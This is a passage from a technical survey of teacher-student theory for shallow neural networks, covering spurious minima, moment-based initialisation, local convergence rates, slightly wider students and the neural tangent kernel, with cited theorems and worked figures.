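Fixing every student vector at length 1 gives a similar rate of 14.12% at equal width, but extra neurons no longer help because the student can no longer shrink the unneeded ones to zero. With 19 student neurons for 17 teacher neurons, the best loss was about 0.355. Forcing the student's vectors to stay perpendicular to each other prevents the leaning that holds reversed neurons in place. The distinct loss levels then disappeared, but training failed altogether at width 17, with losses around 0.22.

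Whether reversed neurons appear depends on the activation. They also appeared with a leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, but not in a few runs with the error function. The error function is odd (reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output), so it has no even part, like ReLU's |z|/2, that a reversed neuron could still match.

### A trap that persists at every width

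For teachers with perpendicular weight vectors, two extra student neurons were enough to avoid spurious minima in nearly all runs. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that for some teachers, spurious minima remain however wide the student is. Their example is a teacher with two inputs and three neurons, whose weights are unit vectors at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student width of three or more, the loss has a spurious local minimum in which all output weights are positive.

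This teacher is a distorted version of the 120-degree teacher from the first section. Its vectors sum to a vector S of length 0.52 instead of zero, so reversing all three gives a loss of |S|²/2 = 0.134. The student can then lower the loss by adjusting its weights. Solving for a zero gradient near the reversed student gives a local minimum with these neurons:

| Student neuron | Angle | Length | Student's mean output on its crease | Teacher's mean output there |
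|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190° | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 320° | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| C | 65° | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The loss is 0.0042, about 0.4% of the loss of a student that always outputs zero. Yet every student vector is at least 40 degrees from the nearest teacher vector.

The last two columns apply the splitting test. Splitting neuron A or B creates a direction in which the loss decreases, as in the six-neuron minimum. Splitting neuron C does not, because the student's output on that crease is already too high and moving two halves apart would raise it further. A wider student can therefore put all its extra neurons in the same direction as C, divide C's length among them in any proportion, and remain at a local minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues base their proof for larger widths on this property of C. At width three, they prove that the minimum exists by enclosing it in a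 small region, much as Safran and Shamir did, but they show that the loss is strongly convex throughout the region and verify the argument in the proof checker Lean.

Zimmermann and colleagues showed that with two inputs, at any stationary point with positive output weights, the student's neurons point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. For this teacher the limit is six directions, so even in a student with a thousand neurons, many must point in the same direction.

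The theorem rules out any proof of recovery for all teachers that rests only on a wide student having no spurious minima. It does not establish how often a random start ends in the spurious minimum. A very wide student begins with neurons in nearly every direction, and these may rarely collapse onto three.

### Adding a linear connection

In these examples, the student reaches a spurious minimum by reversing neurons and then distorting its weights to repair the linear part of its output. A student that can represent the linear part separately doesn't need the distortion. A trainable skip connection, as in the last section, provides this:

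f(x) = b·x + ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

The identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 divides the loss into two pieces. Under Gaussian inputs, |z| is uncorrelated with every linear function, because x and −x are equally likely. Let L₀ be the loss one gets by replacing every ReLU with |z|/2, in both student and teacher. Let W be the sum of the student's vectors and V the sum of the teacher's. Without a skip connection, the loss is

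L₀ + |W − V|²/8

With one, and a teacher that has no linear term of its own, it is

L₀ + |b − (V − W)/2|²/2

In the first formula, the same neurons have to make both pieces small. In the six-neuron minimum, |W − V|²/8 is only 0.0005, so almost all of the 0.025 loss is the increase in L₀ needed to get the linear part nearly right. In the second formula, b can make the second piece zero for any neurons, so they only have to minimise L₀, which stays the same when a vector is reversed.

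This mechanism underlies the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues on teachers whose vectors lie in a plane. The theorem requires positive output weights in the teacher, nonnegative ones in the student, and a student at least as wide as the teacher. It covers the three-neuron teacher whose spurious minima remain however wide the student is.

The proof first shows that a student with an unused neuron cannot be stuck, since turning that neuron in some direction would lower the loss. Any remaining spurious minimum must have all its neurons in the teacher's plane, where each neuron can be treated as a line through the origin because L₀ ignores its sign. The proof then follows the error as a function of the angle around the circle and shows that student and teacher lines would have to alternate. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the widths are equal, the proof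 constructs a direction in which the loss curves downward, so the point is not a minimum.

At zero loss, some of the student's vectors may still be reversed, but they can be identified from the linear term b·x. If a student neuron has −vᵢ instead of vᵢ, its output is too low by vᵢ·x, so b must equal the sum of the teacher vectors that the student has reversed. When the teacher's vectors are linearly independent and the student has the same width as the teacher, only one set of reversals gives that sum. Reversing those vectors again and deleting the linear term gives the teacher's weights.

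The theorem does not cover how long training takes or whether gradient descent keeps the output weights nonnegative. Its result for finite samples covers only minima that remain lowest within a ball of fixed radius. The theorem also does not apply to Safran and Shamir's teachers, because six mutually perpendicular vectors cannot all lie in one plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar assumption is unnecessary, but their argument depends on the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no counterpart in higher dimensions.

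## Starting close to the true weights instead of at random

With 20 perpendicular teacher neurons and a student of equal width, about 19 in 20 random starts end at a spurious minimum. But the loss is bowl-shaped near the teacher's weights, and gradient descent that starts inside the bowl reaches the bottom. So another way to recover the weights is to compute a rough estimate from the data, then refine it with gradient descent.

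### Why gradient descent is fast near the teacher

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. The loss is locally strongly convex around the teacher's weights W* if, throughout some ball centred on W*, the curvature in every direction is at least some m > 0. Let M be the largest curvature in the ball. At a point W in the ball, the gradient equals H(W − W*), where H is the average Hessian along the segment from W* to W. A gradient step of size 1/M therefore leaves the error

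(I − H/M)(W − W*)

Since the eigenvalues of H lie between m and M, each step multiplies the distance to the teacher by at most 1 − m/M. This is called linear convergence, and reaching accuracy ε takes about (M/m) log(1/ε) steps.

At W*, the curvature in a given direction is the mean square of the first-order change in the student's output. It is zero if moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the output to first order. With a linear activation, this happens when weight shifts from one neuron to another. With the activation z² and two neurons of output weight 1, it happens when w₁ moves along w₂ and w₂ moves along −w₁, because the two changes cancel.

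Zhong and colleagues give conditions that exclude both cases. The activation must never decrease and must be either smooth or piecewise linear, and its slope may grow at most polynomially. A number ρ, computed from Gaussian averages of the slope, must also be positive. ReLU, leaky ReLU, squared ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. For the ReLU, ρ is 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091, whatever the length of the weight vectors. For an S-shaped activation, ρ is 0.049 when the weight vectors have length 1, but 0.0002 at length 0.1, where the activation is almost linear, and 0.00005 at length 10, where it is almost a step function.

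For a teacher with five perpendicular unit ReLU neurons, the curvature at W* ranges from 0.091 to about 1.8. Close to this teacher, each step removes about 5% of the remaining distance, so 270 steps reduce it a millionfold. The guarantee is weaker for other teachers and depends on the singular values of W*, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The lower bound on the curvature is proportional to ρ/(κ²λ), where κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and λ is the product of all the singular values after dividing each by the smallest. λ can grow exponentially with the width. For example, it is 1,024 if ten of 20 singular values are twice as large as the other ten. These results assume that the student and teacher have the same width, since extra student neurons create directions without curvature.

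### Finding the directions from moments

To land inside the bowl, Zhong and colleagues use averages of the label times polynomials of the input, called moments. The second moment, the average of y(xxᵀ − I), equals

Σᵢ cᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where uᵢ is the direction of the i-th teacher vector and cᵢ depends on its length and output weight. As in the section on hidden directions, this matrix reveals the space that the vectors span but not the individual vectors.

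The third moment is a tensor, a three-way table of numbers, built from products of three coordinates of each uᵢ. It separates the neurons. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and have equal coefficients, the tensor determines the function (u₁·z)³ + (u₂·z)³. Over unit vectors z, this function peaks at u₁ and u₂ with value 1 and falls to 0.71 halfway between them. More generally, if the directions are linearly independent, no other directions produce the same tensor. The ReLU's third moment is zero, so the algorithm takes the fourth moment and multiplies it by a random vector along one of its four indices, which leaves a three-way tensor.

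Estimating a d × d × d table accurately takes on the order of d³ examples. The algorithm, called tensor initialisation, avoids this in four steps:

1. It estimates the second moment and extracts the k-dimensional space that the teacher's vectors span.
2. It estimates the third-order tensor only within that space. For d = 100 and k = 5, the table has 125 entries instead of a million.
3. It decomposes the small tensor into k directions, each known up to sign.
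4. It solves linear equations from the lower moments for the lengths and signs.

The last step assumes a homogeneous activation, meaning that scaling the input by c > 0 scales the output by a fixed power of c. The size of each output weight can then be absorbed into that neuron's weight vector, so the algorithm only has to find the sign of each output weight, which it does exactly.

Moments alone are an expensive way to get high accuracy, because their error falls like 1/√n, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times the data. But the start only has to reach the bowl. After that, ten times the accuracy costs a fixed number of extra gradient steps. The total is

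d · log(1/ε) · (a polynomial in k, λ and log d)

examples for a relative error of ε in the weights. The failure probability is at most d^(−ct) for a constant c, where t is a parameter that raises the number of examples polynomially.

Each gradient step in this theorem uses fresh examples, because the bound on the empirical curvature holds with high probability only at a point chosen independently of the sample, and after one step the student's weights depend on the sample. The proof also needs the bound along the whole segment to W*. It establishes the bound at many evenly spaced points and uses the activation's smoothness to cover the gaps, so it does not apply to the ReLU, whose slope jumps. The sigmoid is smooth but not homogeneous, so the guarantee of a close enough start does not cover it. The complete theorem covers activations that are both smooth and homogeneous, such as the squared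 ReLU.

In experiments with the squared ReLU, five neurons, ten input dimensions and 10,000 examples, gradient descent worked without fresh samples. It converged fastest from the tensor start. It also converged from a random start if the student was given the correct output weights, but not if both layers started at random.

### Using the same examples at every step

Two papers from 2018 remove the need for fresh examples by proving their bounds for all points in the ball at once, so the bounds hold even though the student's position depends on the data. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) proves such bounds for the gradient of a ReLU network, and *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (Fu, Chi and Liang) proves them for the Hessian of a sigmoid network that classifies inputs.

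| | Zhong and colleagues | Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Smooth and homogeneous | ReLU, output weights 1 | Sigmoid, outputs averaged |
| Labels | Exact teacher output | Teacher output plus noise | 0 or 1, with the teacher's output as the probability of 1 |
| Examples | Fresh at each step | Reused | Reused |
| Final distance to W* | Any ε | Order √(d log n / n) | Order √(d log n / n) |
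| Chance that the local guarantee fails | At most d^(−ct) per step | Order d⁻¹⁰ | Order d⁻¹⁰ |

The remaining distance has different causes in the last two columns. Random 0/1 labels move the minimum of the empirical loss slightly away from W*, and gradient descent converges to that shifted minimum. In the ReLU theorem, an error term remains even without label noise, because the bound on the gap between the sample gradient and the population gradient does not shrink as the student approaches W*. The theorem therefore does not prove exact recovery from a finite noiseless sample, although the error fell below a thousandth in the noiseless experiments.

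Its required sample size is also pessimistic. It is linear in d but includes the factor K⁹κ¹⁰, where K is the number of neurons. With K = 5 and κ = 2, this factor is two billion, while the experiments succeeded with thousands of examples.

Fu and colleagues also removed the requirement that the activation be homogeneous for tensor initialization. Their method requires only that a certain moment always increase, or always decrease, with the length of a teacher vector, so that the moment determines the length. Sigmoid and tanh meet this condition.

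### Why these theorems don't cover a random start

For the ReLU, Zhang, Yu and colleagues require the start to lie within cσ/(λκ³K²) of W*, where σ is the smallest singular value and c is a small constant. In the best case, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and this radius is c/K². With K = 5, that is only 0.04 even if c is 1. A student with tiny random weights is about √5 ≈ 2.2 away from the teacher, more than 50 times too far. Restarts don't help, because even in ten dimensions, five random unit vectors land within 0.04 of the teacher with probability below 10⁻⁶⁵.

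A sharper proof might enlarge the ball, but not enough to include the tiny random starts near the origin. For six neurons, the spurious minimum is 1.83 from the teacher and the origin is √6 ≈ 2.45 from it. Any ball around the teacher that reaches those starts therefore also contains a spurious minimum, so the loss cannot be strongly convex throughout that ball.

Random starts outside the ball often still succeed. In the ReLU experiment with five neurons and ten input dimensions, a standard Gaussian start also converged, but more slowly at first. This agrees with the earlier finding that random starts seem to fail only with six or more neurons.

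### Teachers close to the identity

If the teacher's weights are known to lie near a particular matrix, training can start there. Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, studied networks with d inputs and d neurons whose weight matrix is I + W, where I is the identity matrix. The output is the sum of ReLU((eᵢ + wᵢ)·x), where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate axis. Only W is drawn at random at the start, so each student neuron begins near its own axis.

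The theorem requires d ≥ 100, and the largest singular values of the teacher's W* and the student's initial W must both be at most a small constant. The proof assumes this constant is below 1/100, so every teacher vector lies within 0.6 degrees of its coordinate axis. A Gaussian W whose entries have standard deviation s/√d has a largest singular value of about 2s, so the usual 1/√d scaling is allowed only if s is at most about 0.005.

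Even this close to the teacher, the gradient can initially point away from it. The cause is the difference between the summed lengths of the teacher's and the student's vectors. This difference can be of order √d, and it pushes every student neuron along its own direction, whether or not that neuron is too short. Training then has two phases:

- The difference in total length shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηd/2 per step, for step size η, until it is small. This takes at most 1/(16η) steps, and W stays small throughout.
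- From then on, the negative gradient always has a component toward W*, with an inner product of at least 0.03 times the squared distance. Li and Yuan call this one-point convexity. It is weaker than strong convexity, but it is enough for stochastic gradient descent to bring the expected squared distance down at a rate of about log T/T in the number of steps T.

In an experiment with 100 neurons, the teacher's vectors were typically about 30 degrees from their axes, far outside the theorem's range. Training still recovered W* from all five random starts. It failed to recover W* without the identity part, which left an ordinary random start. The difference comes from knowing which axis each teacher neuron is near, much like the assumption about the fixed vector in the shortcut construction for convolutional filters.

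### Recovery from second derivatives

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, recover networks with more neurons than inputs, which the theorems above exclude by assuming linearly independent teacher vectors. Their teacher has D inputs and m neurons, and computes the sum of g(wⱼ·x + τⱼ), where the wⱼ are random unit vectors, the τⱼ are biases, and g is a known smooth activation. The second derivatives of the teacher at an input x form the matrix

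Σⱼ g″(wⱼ·x + τⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

At every x, this is a combination of the same m matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. The algorithm estimates this combination at many random inputs by comparing the teacher's outputs at neighbouring points, then computes the space S that the m matrices span. The vectors wⱼ must be linearly dependent when m > D, but the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ can be independent for m up to about D²/2, the dimension of the space of symmetric matrices.

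The next step is to find unit vectors u whose matrix uuᵀ lies in S. Gradient ascent from a random u maximises the squared length of the projection of uuᵀ onto S, which reaches its largest possible value, 1, at ±wⱼ. A run that stops at a lower value is therefore easy to recognise and discard. If each neuron is equally likely to turn up, finding all of them takes on the order of m log m successful runs. Higher derivatives along the recovered directions then give the signs and approximate biases, and gradient descent on the usual squared loss refines only the biases.

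When the number of neurons m is at least D, the theorem requires m log² m ≤ D²/C for a constant C. Its guarantee holds with a probability that tends to 1 as D and the number of sampled matrices grow. It assumes that the learner knows m and can query the teacher at any point without noise. The activation needs three bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU, and the biases must be small, within about ±0.6 for tanh. The running time is proved to be polynomial only if m is proportional to D. For larger m, the algorithm may get stuck at false maxima, and no theorem bounds how many runs it needs.

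In an experiment on a tanh network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the method found the weights in under two minutes. Stochastic gradient descent from an ordinary start had not identified the same network after 50 minutes at several learning rates.

### Sparse networks

If most of the teacher's weights are zero, recovering them can be turned into a linear problem. On a given data set, a ReLU neuron is a linear function multiplied by an on/off pattern that records which examples activate it. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) list the possible patterns and give each one its own weight vector. The network's output is then linear in w, the long vector formed by joining these weight vectors, and w is almost entirely zero. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, alternates a gradient step on the squared error with a step that keeps the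 largest entries of w and sets the rest to zero.

Under the theorem's conditions, the algorithm recovers the teacher's weights with high probability from Gaussian inputs, at a linear rate and from any start. It uses only noiseless input-output examples. Every pattern must be active on a constant fraction of the examples, and any two patterns must differ on a constant fraction. The algorithm must also keep at least 32 times as many entries as the teacher has nonzero weights.

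A complete list of patterns conflicts with these requirements. As a weight vector with two nonzero entries turns gradually, its pattern changes at one example at a time, so the list contains nearly identical patterns. The claimed uniqueness also fails for a complete list because of the ReLU identity. The teacher ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) outputs x₁, and so does the sum of two blocks, one active when x₂ ≥ 0 and the other when x₂ < 0, each with weight 1 on x₁. Both solutions have two nonzero weights and fit any data equally well, so uniqueness fails for any list that contains both of these opposite pairs of patterns.

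A complete list is also far too long to use. For 100 inputs, 50,000 examples and two nonzero weights per neuron, the paper's bound on the number of patterns is about 5 × 10¹³. The experiments instead draw random patterns and update them during training. On a teacher with ten hidden neurons, ten outputs and a budget of ten nonzero weights, the method reached a squared error about 240 times lower than a standard pruning method, and took 3 seconds instead of 28. The experiments compare only outputs, so they support function recovery but do not test whether the algorithm found the teacher's weights.

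## Students slightly wider than the teacher: slower convergence and shared neurons

Fast convergence near the true weights depends on the student having exactly as many neurons as the teacher. In practice nobody knows the teacher's width, and training also runs into far fewer spurious minima when the student has one or two spare neurons. But spare neurons leave the individual weights undetermined and slow the final convergence.

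### Several neurons, one teacher vector

A teacher with a single ReLU neuron, whose weight vector v has length 1, outputs zero wherever v·x < 0. If a student that adds up n ≥ 2 ReLU neurons w₁, …, wₙ has zero loss, each of its neurons must also output zero there, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so cannot cancel. This means wᵢ = cᵢv with cᵢ ≥ 0. On the remaining inputs, the two networks agree if the cᵢ add up to 1, in any proportions. For a student wider than its teacher, weight recovery means that every neuron points along a teacher vector or is zero, and that the neurons sharing a teacher vector sum to it.

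The loss near these solutions is flatter than a quadratic bowl. A single student neuron of length 1, tilted by a small angle t from v, has a loss of about t²/4. If two neurons are instead tilted by t to opposite sides of v, with w₁ + w₂ = v, their outputs add up to exactly v·x where both fire, and the teacher also outputs zero where neither fires. Errors occur only near the crease v·x = 0, where one neuron fires without the other. These inputs make up a fraction 2t/π of the total, the error on them is of order t, and the loss is t³/(6π). At a tilt of one degree, the single neuron has a loss of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the pair 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) point out the same change from t² to t³ for the activation |z| in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*. Because of this change, the loss is not strongly convex around the solutions, so the usual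 proof of fast convergence fails.

### One teacher neuron, two or more student neurons

Xu and Du analysed gradient descent on the population loss for this teacher, with Gaussian inputs, output weights fixed at 1 and very small Gaussian initial weights. Training has three phases.

1. **Alignment.** The student neurons are too short to affect each other, so each one turns toward v as a single neuron would. All the angles become small while the combined length is still far below 1.
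2. **Growth.** The gradient is now nearly the same for every student neuron, and each one grows at half the missing length. With n neurons, the missing length shrinks like e^(−ns/2) in training time s, so a wider student finishes this phase sooner.
3. **Slow finish.** The sum of the student neurons is close to v, but the neurons still tilt away from v in different directions, and these tilts disappear slowly.

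To see why the finish is slow, compare the gradients of two student neurons. On inputs where both fire, the error pulls them equally, so it cannot change the difference between them. Only the inputs where exactly one fires can do that. These are a fraction of order t of all inputs, with an error of order t, so the force that closes the gap is of order t². For the symmetric pair above, the gradient formula gives

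dt/ds ≈ −t²/π

and therefore t ≈ π/s. A single neuron's error covers half of all inputs, so its restoring force is proportional to t and its angle shrinks exponentially.

Substituting t = π/s into the pair's loss gives about 1.64/s³. With all constants set to one, a loss of 1/s³ reaches 10⁻¹² after 10,000 units of time, whereas e^(−s) gets there after 28. The pair's real constant changes this only slightly:

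| Loss | Time, one neuron | Tilt, one neuron | Time, symmetric pair | Tilt, symmetric pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 0.11° | 118 | 1.5° |
| 10⁻⁹ | 21 | 0.004° | 1,180 | 0.15° |
| 10⁻¹² | 28 | 0.0001° | 11,800 | 0.015° |

The wider student's weights also converge more slowly than its function. At the same loss of 10⁻¹², the pair is tilted more than 100 times as far as the single neuron.

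### The upper and lower bounds

Xu and Du's convergence theorem holds for every n ≥ 2. After the first two phases, T more steps of size η reduce the loss to at most order n⁴/(ηT)³. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the input dimension is at least of order log(n/δ).

The proof of the third phase rests on a lower bound for the gradient,

|∇L| ≥ c L^(2/3)

for some c > 0 that depends on n. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate |∇L|², so L^(−1/3) grows at least linearly in time, which gives the 1/s³ rate. In a bowl, |∇L| is at least of order √L, and the same reasoning gives exponential convergence. Zhou, Ge and Jin had earlier proved only |∇L| ≥ cL, which gives a rate of 1/s.

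The stronger bound also keeps the student neurons away from the origin, where the loss isn't smooth. The gradient falls like 1/s², so the neurons move only a short distance in total during the third phase. Each keeps a length between 1/(4n) and 4/n, so the neurons share the teacher's vector fairly evenly and none shrinks to zero.

The theorem requires extremely small initial weights. Their standard deviation σ must be at most of order n^(−4226)/√d, which for two student neurons is 10⁻¹²⁷²/√d, and the step size η must be smaller still. The slowdown also occurs with much larger initial weights. In Xu and Du's simulations with σ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, it appeared at every width above one.

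The matching lower bound for gradient flow shows that the slow rate is typical. Xu and Du track Z, the sum over all pairs of student neurons of the distance between their components perpendicular to v. They prove that Z falls no faster than 1/s and that the loss is at least of order Z³. Fast convergence is possible from special starts where Z = 0. If all the student neurons are identical, they behave like a single neuron that learns v/n, and if they all lie along v, only their total length has to change. A random start has probability zero of being one of these, and training doesn't drift into them because perpendicular components that point in nearly the same direction turn away from each other.

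The power of three comes from the ReLU's kink. Xu and Du cite experiments by Richert and colleagues with the smooth error function, in which the loss fell like 1/T². With a smooth activation, opposite tilts cause an error of order t² on most inputs, instead of the ReLU's error of order t on a few. The loss is then of order t⁴ and the restoring force is of order t³, so t ∝ 1/√s and the loss is proportional to 1/s².

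According to *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024), gradient descent with an adaptive step size avoids this slowdown and converges at a nearly exponential rate on the same problem. Part of the method is the Polyak step, whose size is the current loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. For the symmetric pair, this size is π/(3t), so the steps get longer as the neurons align, and each one removes a third of the remaining tilt. Such long steps would overshoot if the total length were slightly wrong, so training also needs ordinary short steps to correct the length.

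### Several teacher neurons, starting near the solution

Zhou, Ge and Jin allow any number r of teacher neurons and any student with at least r neurons. Their activation is |z|, so flipping the sign of a neuron's input weight vector doesn't change its output. ReLU labels reduce to this case after subtracting the best linear fit, for the same reason that a skip connection helps. Each student neuron's output weight equals the length of its input weight vector, which keeps the loss smooth near the origin.

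If the loss starts below a certain threshold, gradient descent on the population loss brings it below any ε in a number of steps proportional to r/(εη), whatever the student's width. In the limit, every student neuron that doesn't vanish lies along a teacher vector. The proof first shows that when the loss L is low, each teacher vector vᵢ has a student neuron within an angle of order L^(1/3), because |vᵢ·x| has a kink at the crease of vᵢ that neurons with creases elsewhere, being nearly linear there, cannot reproduce. The next step is to show that the student neurons nearest to vᵢ sum to almost exactly vᵢ. The loss then falls if each nearby neuron moves toward its share of vᵢ and the stray ones shrink to zero.

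The theorem assumes that the starting loss is already below a threshold. In the proof, this threshold scales as Δ³⁶/r¹⁶² for r teacher vectors of length 1, where Δ is the smallest angle between them. For two perpendicular vectors, it is about 10⁻⁴², ignoring constants. Zhou, Ge and Jin also give two ways to reach the threshold, but both need enormous networks. With student neurons in random directions and fitted lengths, the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension. If the algorithm first estimates the teacher's subspace and draws the neurons inside it, the width is exponential only in r, but two teacher neurons still require about 10⁴² student neurons.

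### Learning the directions late in training

The methods that use second-order information find the subspace that the teacher's vectors span early in training, and often stop training the weight vectors at that point. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, show that the individual directions can emerge at the end. They study ReLU networks whose output weights can have either sign, after subtracting the constant and linear parts of the labels. Their algorithm has three stages:

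1. One gradient step moves the student neurons into the teacher's subspace. If the student is wide enough, at least one neuron lands close to each teacher direction.
2. A convex program adjusts the output weights, with a penalty on the total size of the neurons.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that the algorithm halves from one epoch to the next.

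With high probability, the loss falls below any given ε in a number of steps polynomial in d, 1/ε and the width. As ε tends to zero, every student neuron either vanishes or lines up with a teacher neuron, up to sign. The required width is exponential in the dimension of the subspace but doesn't depend on ε. If the weight vectors stayed fixed after the first stage, the width would have to grow as ε shrinks.

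Weight decay is needed because neurons with opposite output weights can cancel. Two neurons with the same direction and sizes +1.5 and −0.5 compute the same function as one neuron of size 1, so the squared error is the same for both. Weight decay penalizes total size, which is 2 for the pair, and reduces it to 1. It also discourages tilted pairs, because two neurons tilted by an angle t on either side of v need a total length of 1/cos t to sum to v. Any fixed penalty would shift the minimum away from the teacher, so the algorithm reduces the penalty step by step.

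No one has yet proved that gradient descent on both layers gets from the early stage of training to the final one, so Zhou and Ge use a convex program for the middle stage.

### When each student neuron has already chosen a teacher

Zhu, Liu and Cevher's *How Gradient Descent Balances Features* (2025) extends Xu and Du's three-phase analysis to k perpendicular teacher vectors of equal length, with ReLU neurons and output weights fixed at 1. Each student neuron aligns with its nearest teacher vector, the groups grow, and the loss then falls as 1/T³, with probability at least 1 − δ. If mᵢ student neurons share a teacher vector of length 1, each ends up with a length between 1/(4mᵢ) and 4/mᵢ.

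The theorem makes two assumptions about the starting weights. Every student neuron must make an angle clearly below 90 degrees with one teacher vector and be almost perpendicular to all the others. Each teacher vector must also have between a third and three times the average number of student neurons matched to it in this way.

A random start in high dimension doesn't meet the first assumption, and early training may not produce weights that do. In Li and colleagues' two-neuron problem, for example, both student neurons first turn to the average of the teacher vectors. Zhu and colleagues say the analysis without this assumption is unsolved. The assumption also excludes the reversed neurons that cause spurious minima, because it requires each student neuron to start on the correct side of its teacher.

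Whether the second assumption holds depends on chance. If 12 student neurons choose among four teachers at random, every teacher gets at least one in about 87% of cases. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) studies a simplified loss under which student neurons don't interact, and each converges to the teacher direction it overlaps with most at the start. Covering all k perpendicular directions then takes about k log k student neurons, and no fixed multiple of k is enough for every k. For k = 20, 149 student neurons give a 99% chance of covering every direction.

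### Matching neurons without Gaussian inputs

*Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2019) does not assume Gaussian inputs. Its theorem concerns a student that is at least as wide as its teacher and has a small gradient at every training example. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, a neuron's gradient signal at an example is its output weight times the student's error, or zero if the neuron is off. If every neuron's signal is zero at every example, the student makes no error on any example where a neuron with a nonzero output weight is on.

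If a teacher neuron's crease passes through such a region, some student neuron must have the same crease, which Tian calls specialisation. If the teacher neuron has no bias, the matching student neuron may still point the opposite way, because the definition uses the sine of the angle. A student neuron that matches no teacher neuron contributes nothing to the output if other student neurons are active along its crease, so it can be deleted.

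A finite-sample version guarantees a match within ε from about K^(5/2)d²/ε examples, where K is the total number of hidden neurons in the two networks. Training must also include copies of each example shifted slightly along every coordinate, which raises the total to order d³. The gradient has to be below a threshold proportional to the teacher neuron's output weight, so neurons with large output weights can be matched while the gradient is still fairly large. In Tian's experiments, students matched these neurons first, and students as wide as the teacher got stuck while wider ones matched more of its neurons.

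Tian assumes, but does not prove, that training reaches this state. Ordinary convergence to a stationary point is not enough, because at a spurious minimum the gradients of individual examples average to zero without all being zero. For deeper networks, the theorem covers only the lowest layer, and the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with depth.

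## Very wide networks: fitting the data without finding the weights

A student with one or two spare neurons can still end up with every neuron either at zero or pointing along a teacher vector. The best-known convergence theorems concern much wider students, whose number of neurons m exceeds a large power of the number of training examples n. Gradient descent then reaches zero training loss from nearly every random start. But each neuron hardly moves, so the final weights stay close to their random initial values.

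### Small movements that add up

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, train the network

f(x) = (1/√m) ( a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ·x) )

on inputs of length 1. The coordinates of each wᵣ start as standard normal numbers. Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. A sum of m terms with random signs is typically of order √m, so the factor 1/√m brings the initial output down to order 1.

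Suppose the only training example is x, and the network's output on it is too low by 1. Gradient descent moves only the neurons that fire on x, about half of the total. Each moves the same distance, along x if its output weight is +1 and against x if it is −1. If that distance is c/√m, each active neuron raises the output by c/m. Together the m/2 active neurons raise it by c/2, so closing the gap takes c = 2. With m = 100, about 50 neurons each move 0.2. With m = 10,000, about 5,000 neurons each move 0.02.

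With 100 perpendicular examples in 100 dimensions, each with an error of size 1, a neuron fires on about 50 of them. It moves 2/√m along each of those 50 directions, so it travels √50 times as far as before. Its initial length is about 10.

| Width m | Distance moved, one example | Distance moved, 100 examples | Largest turn, 100 examples | Neurons that stop firing on a given example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
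| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 8° | about 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.8° | about 0.4% |

The last column shows why training is easy. As long as w·x keeps its sign, ReLU(w·x) is a linear function of w. If no neuron ever switched on or off, the outputs on the training examples would be linear in the weights, and training would be linear regression, which has no spurious minima. Training gets closer to this linear case as the network gets wider.

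### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described the limit of infinite width. When gradient flow corrects an error at an input x′, the output at another input x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to all the weights. This function K is the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches an explicit formula at the random start and then stays constant. The formula depends only on the depth, the activation and the variances used to draw the weights. Training then amounts to a kernel method, which predicts from fixed similarities between inputs. The proof assumes a smoother activation than the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues doubt that this is necessary.

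In the network above, only the vectors wᵣ are trained. For two training inputs at an angle t, the limiting kernel is

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) (π − t) / (2π)

because a random neuron fires on both inputs with probability (π − t)/(2π). If u is the list of outputs on the training examples and y the list of labels, gradient flow gives du/ds = H(y − u). The error along each eigenvector of H then shrinks exponentially, and the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ sets the slowest rate. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For two perpendicular inputs λ₀ is 0.5. For two inputs 10 degrees apart it is only 0.035, since the network may have to give quite different outputs at nearly the same point.

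At finite width H changes during training, and the proof has to bound the change:

1. If the network is wide enough, H at the random start is close to its limit with high probability.
2. If no neuron has moved farther than R, a neuron can have switched on or off on an example only if |w·x| was below R at the start, which has probability less than 0.8R. For R of order δλ₀/n², where δ is the allowed failure probability, so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.
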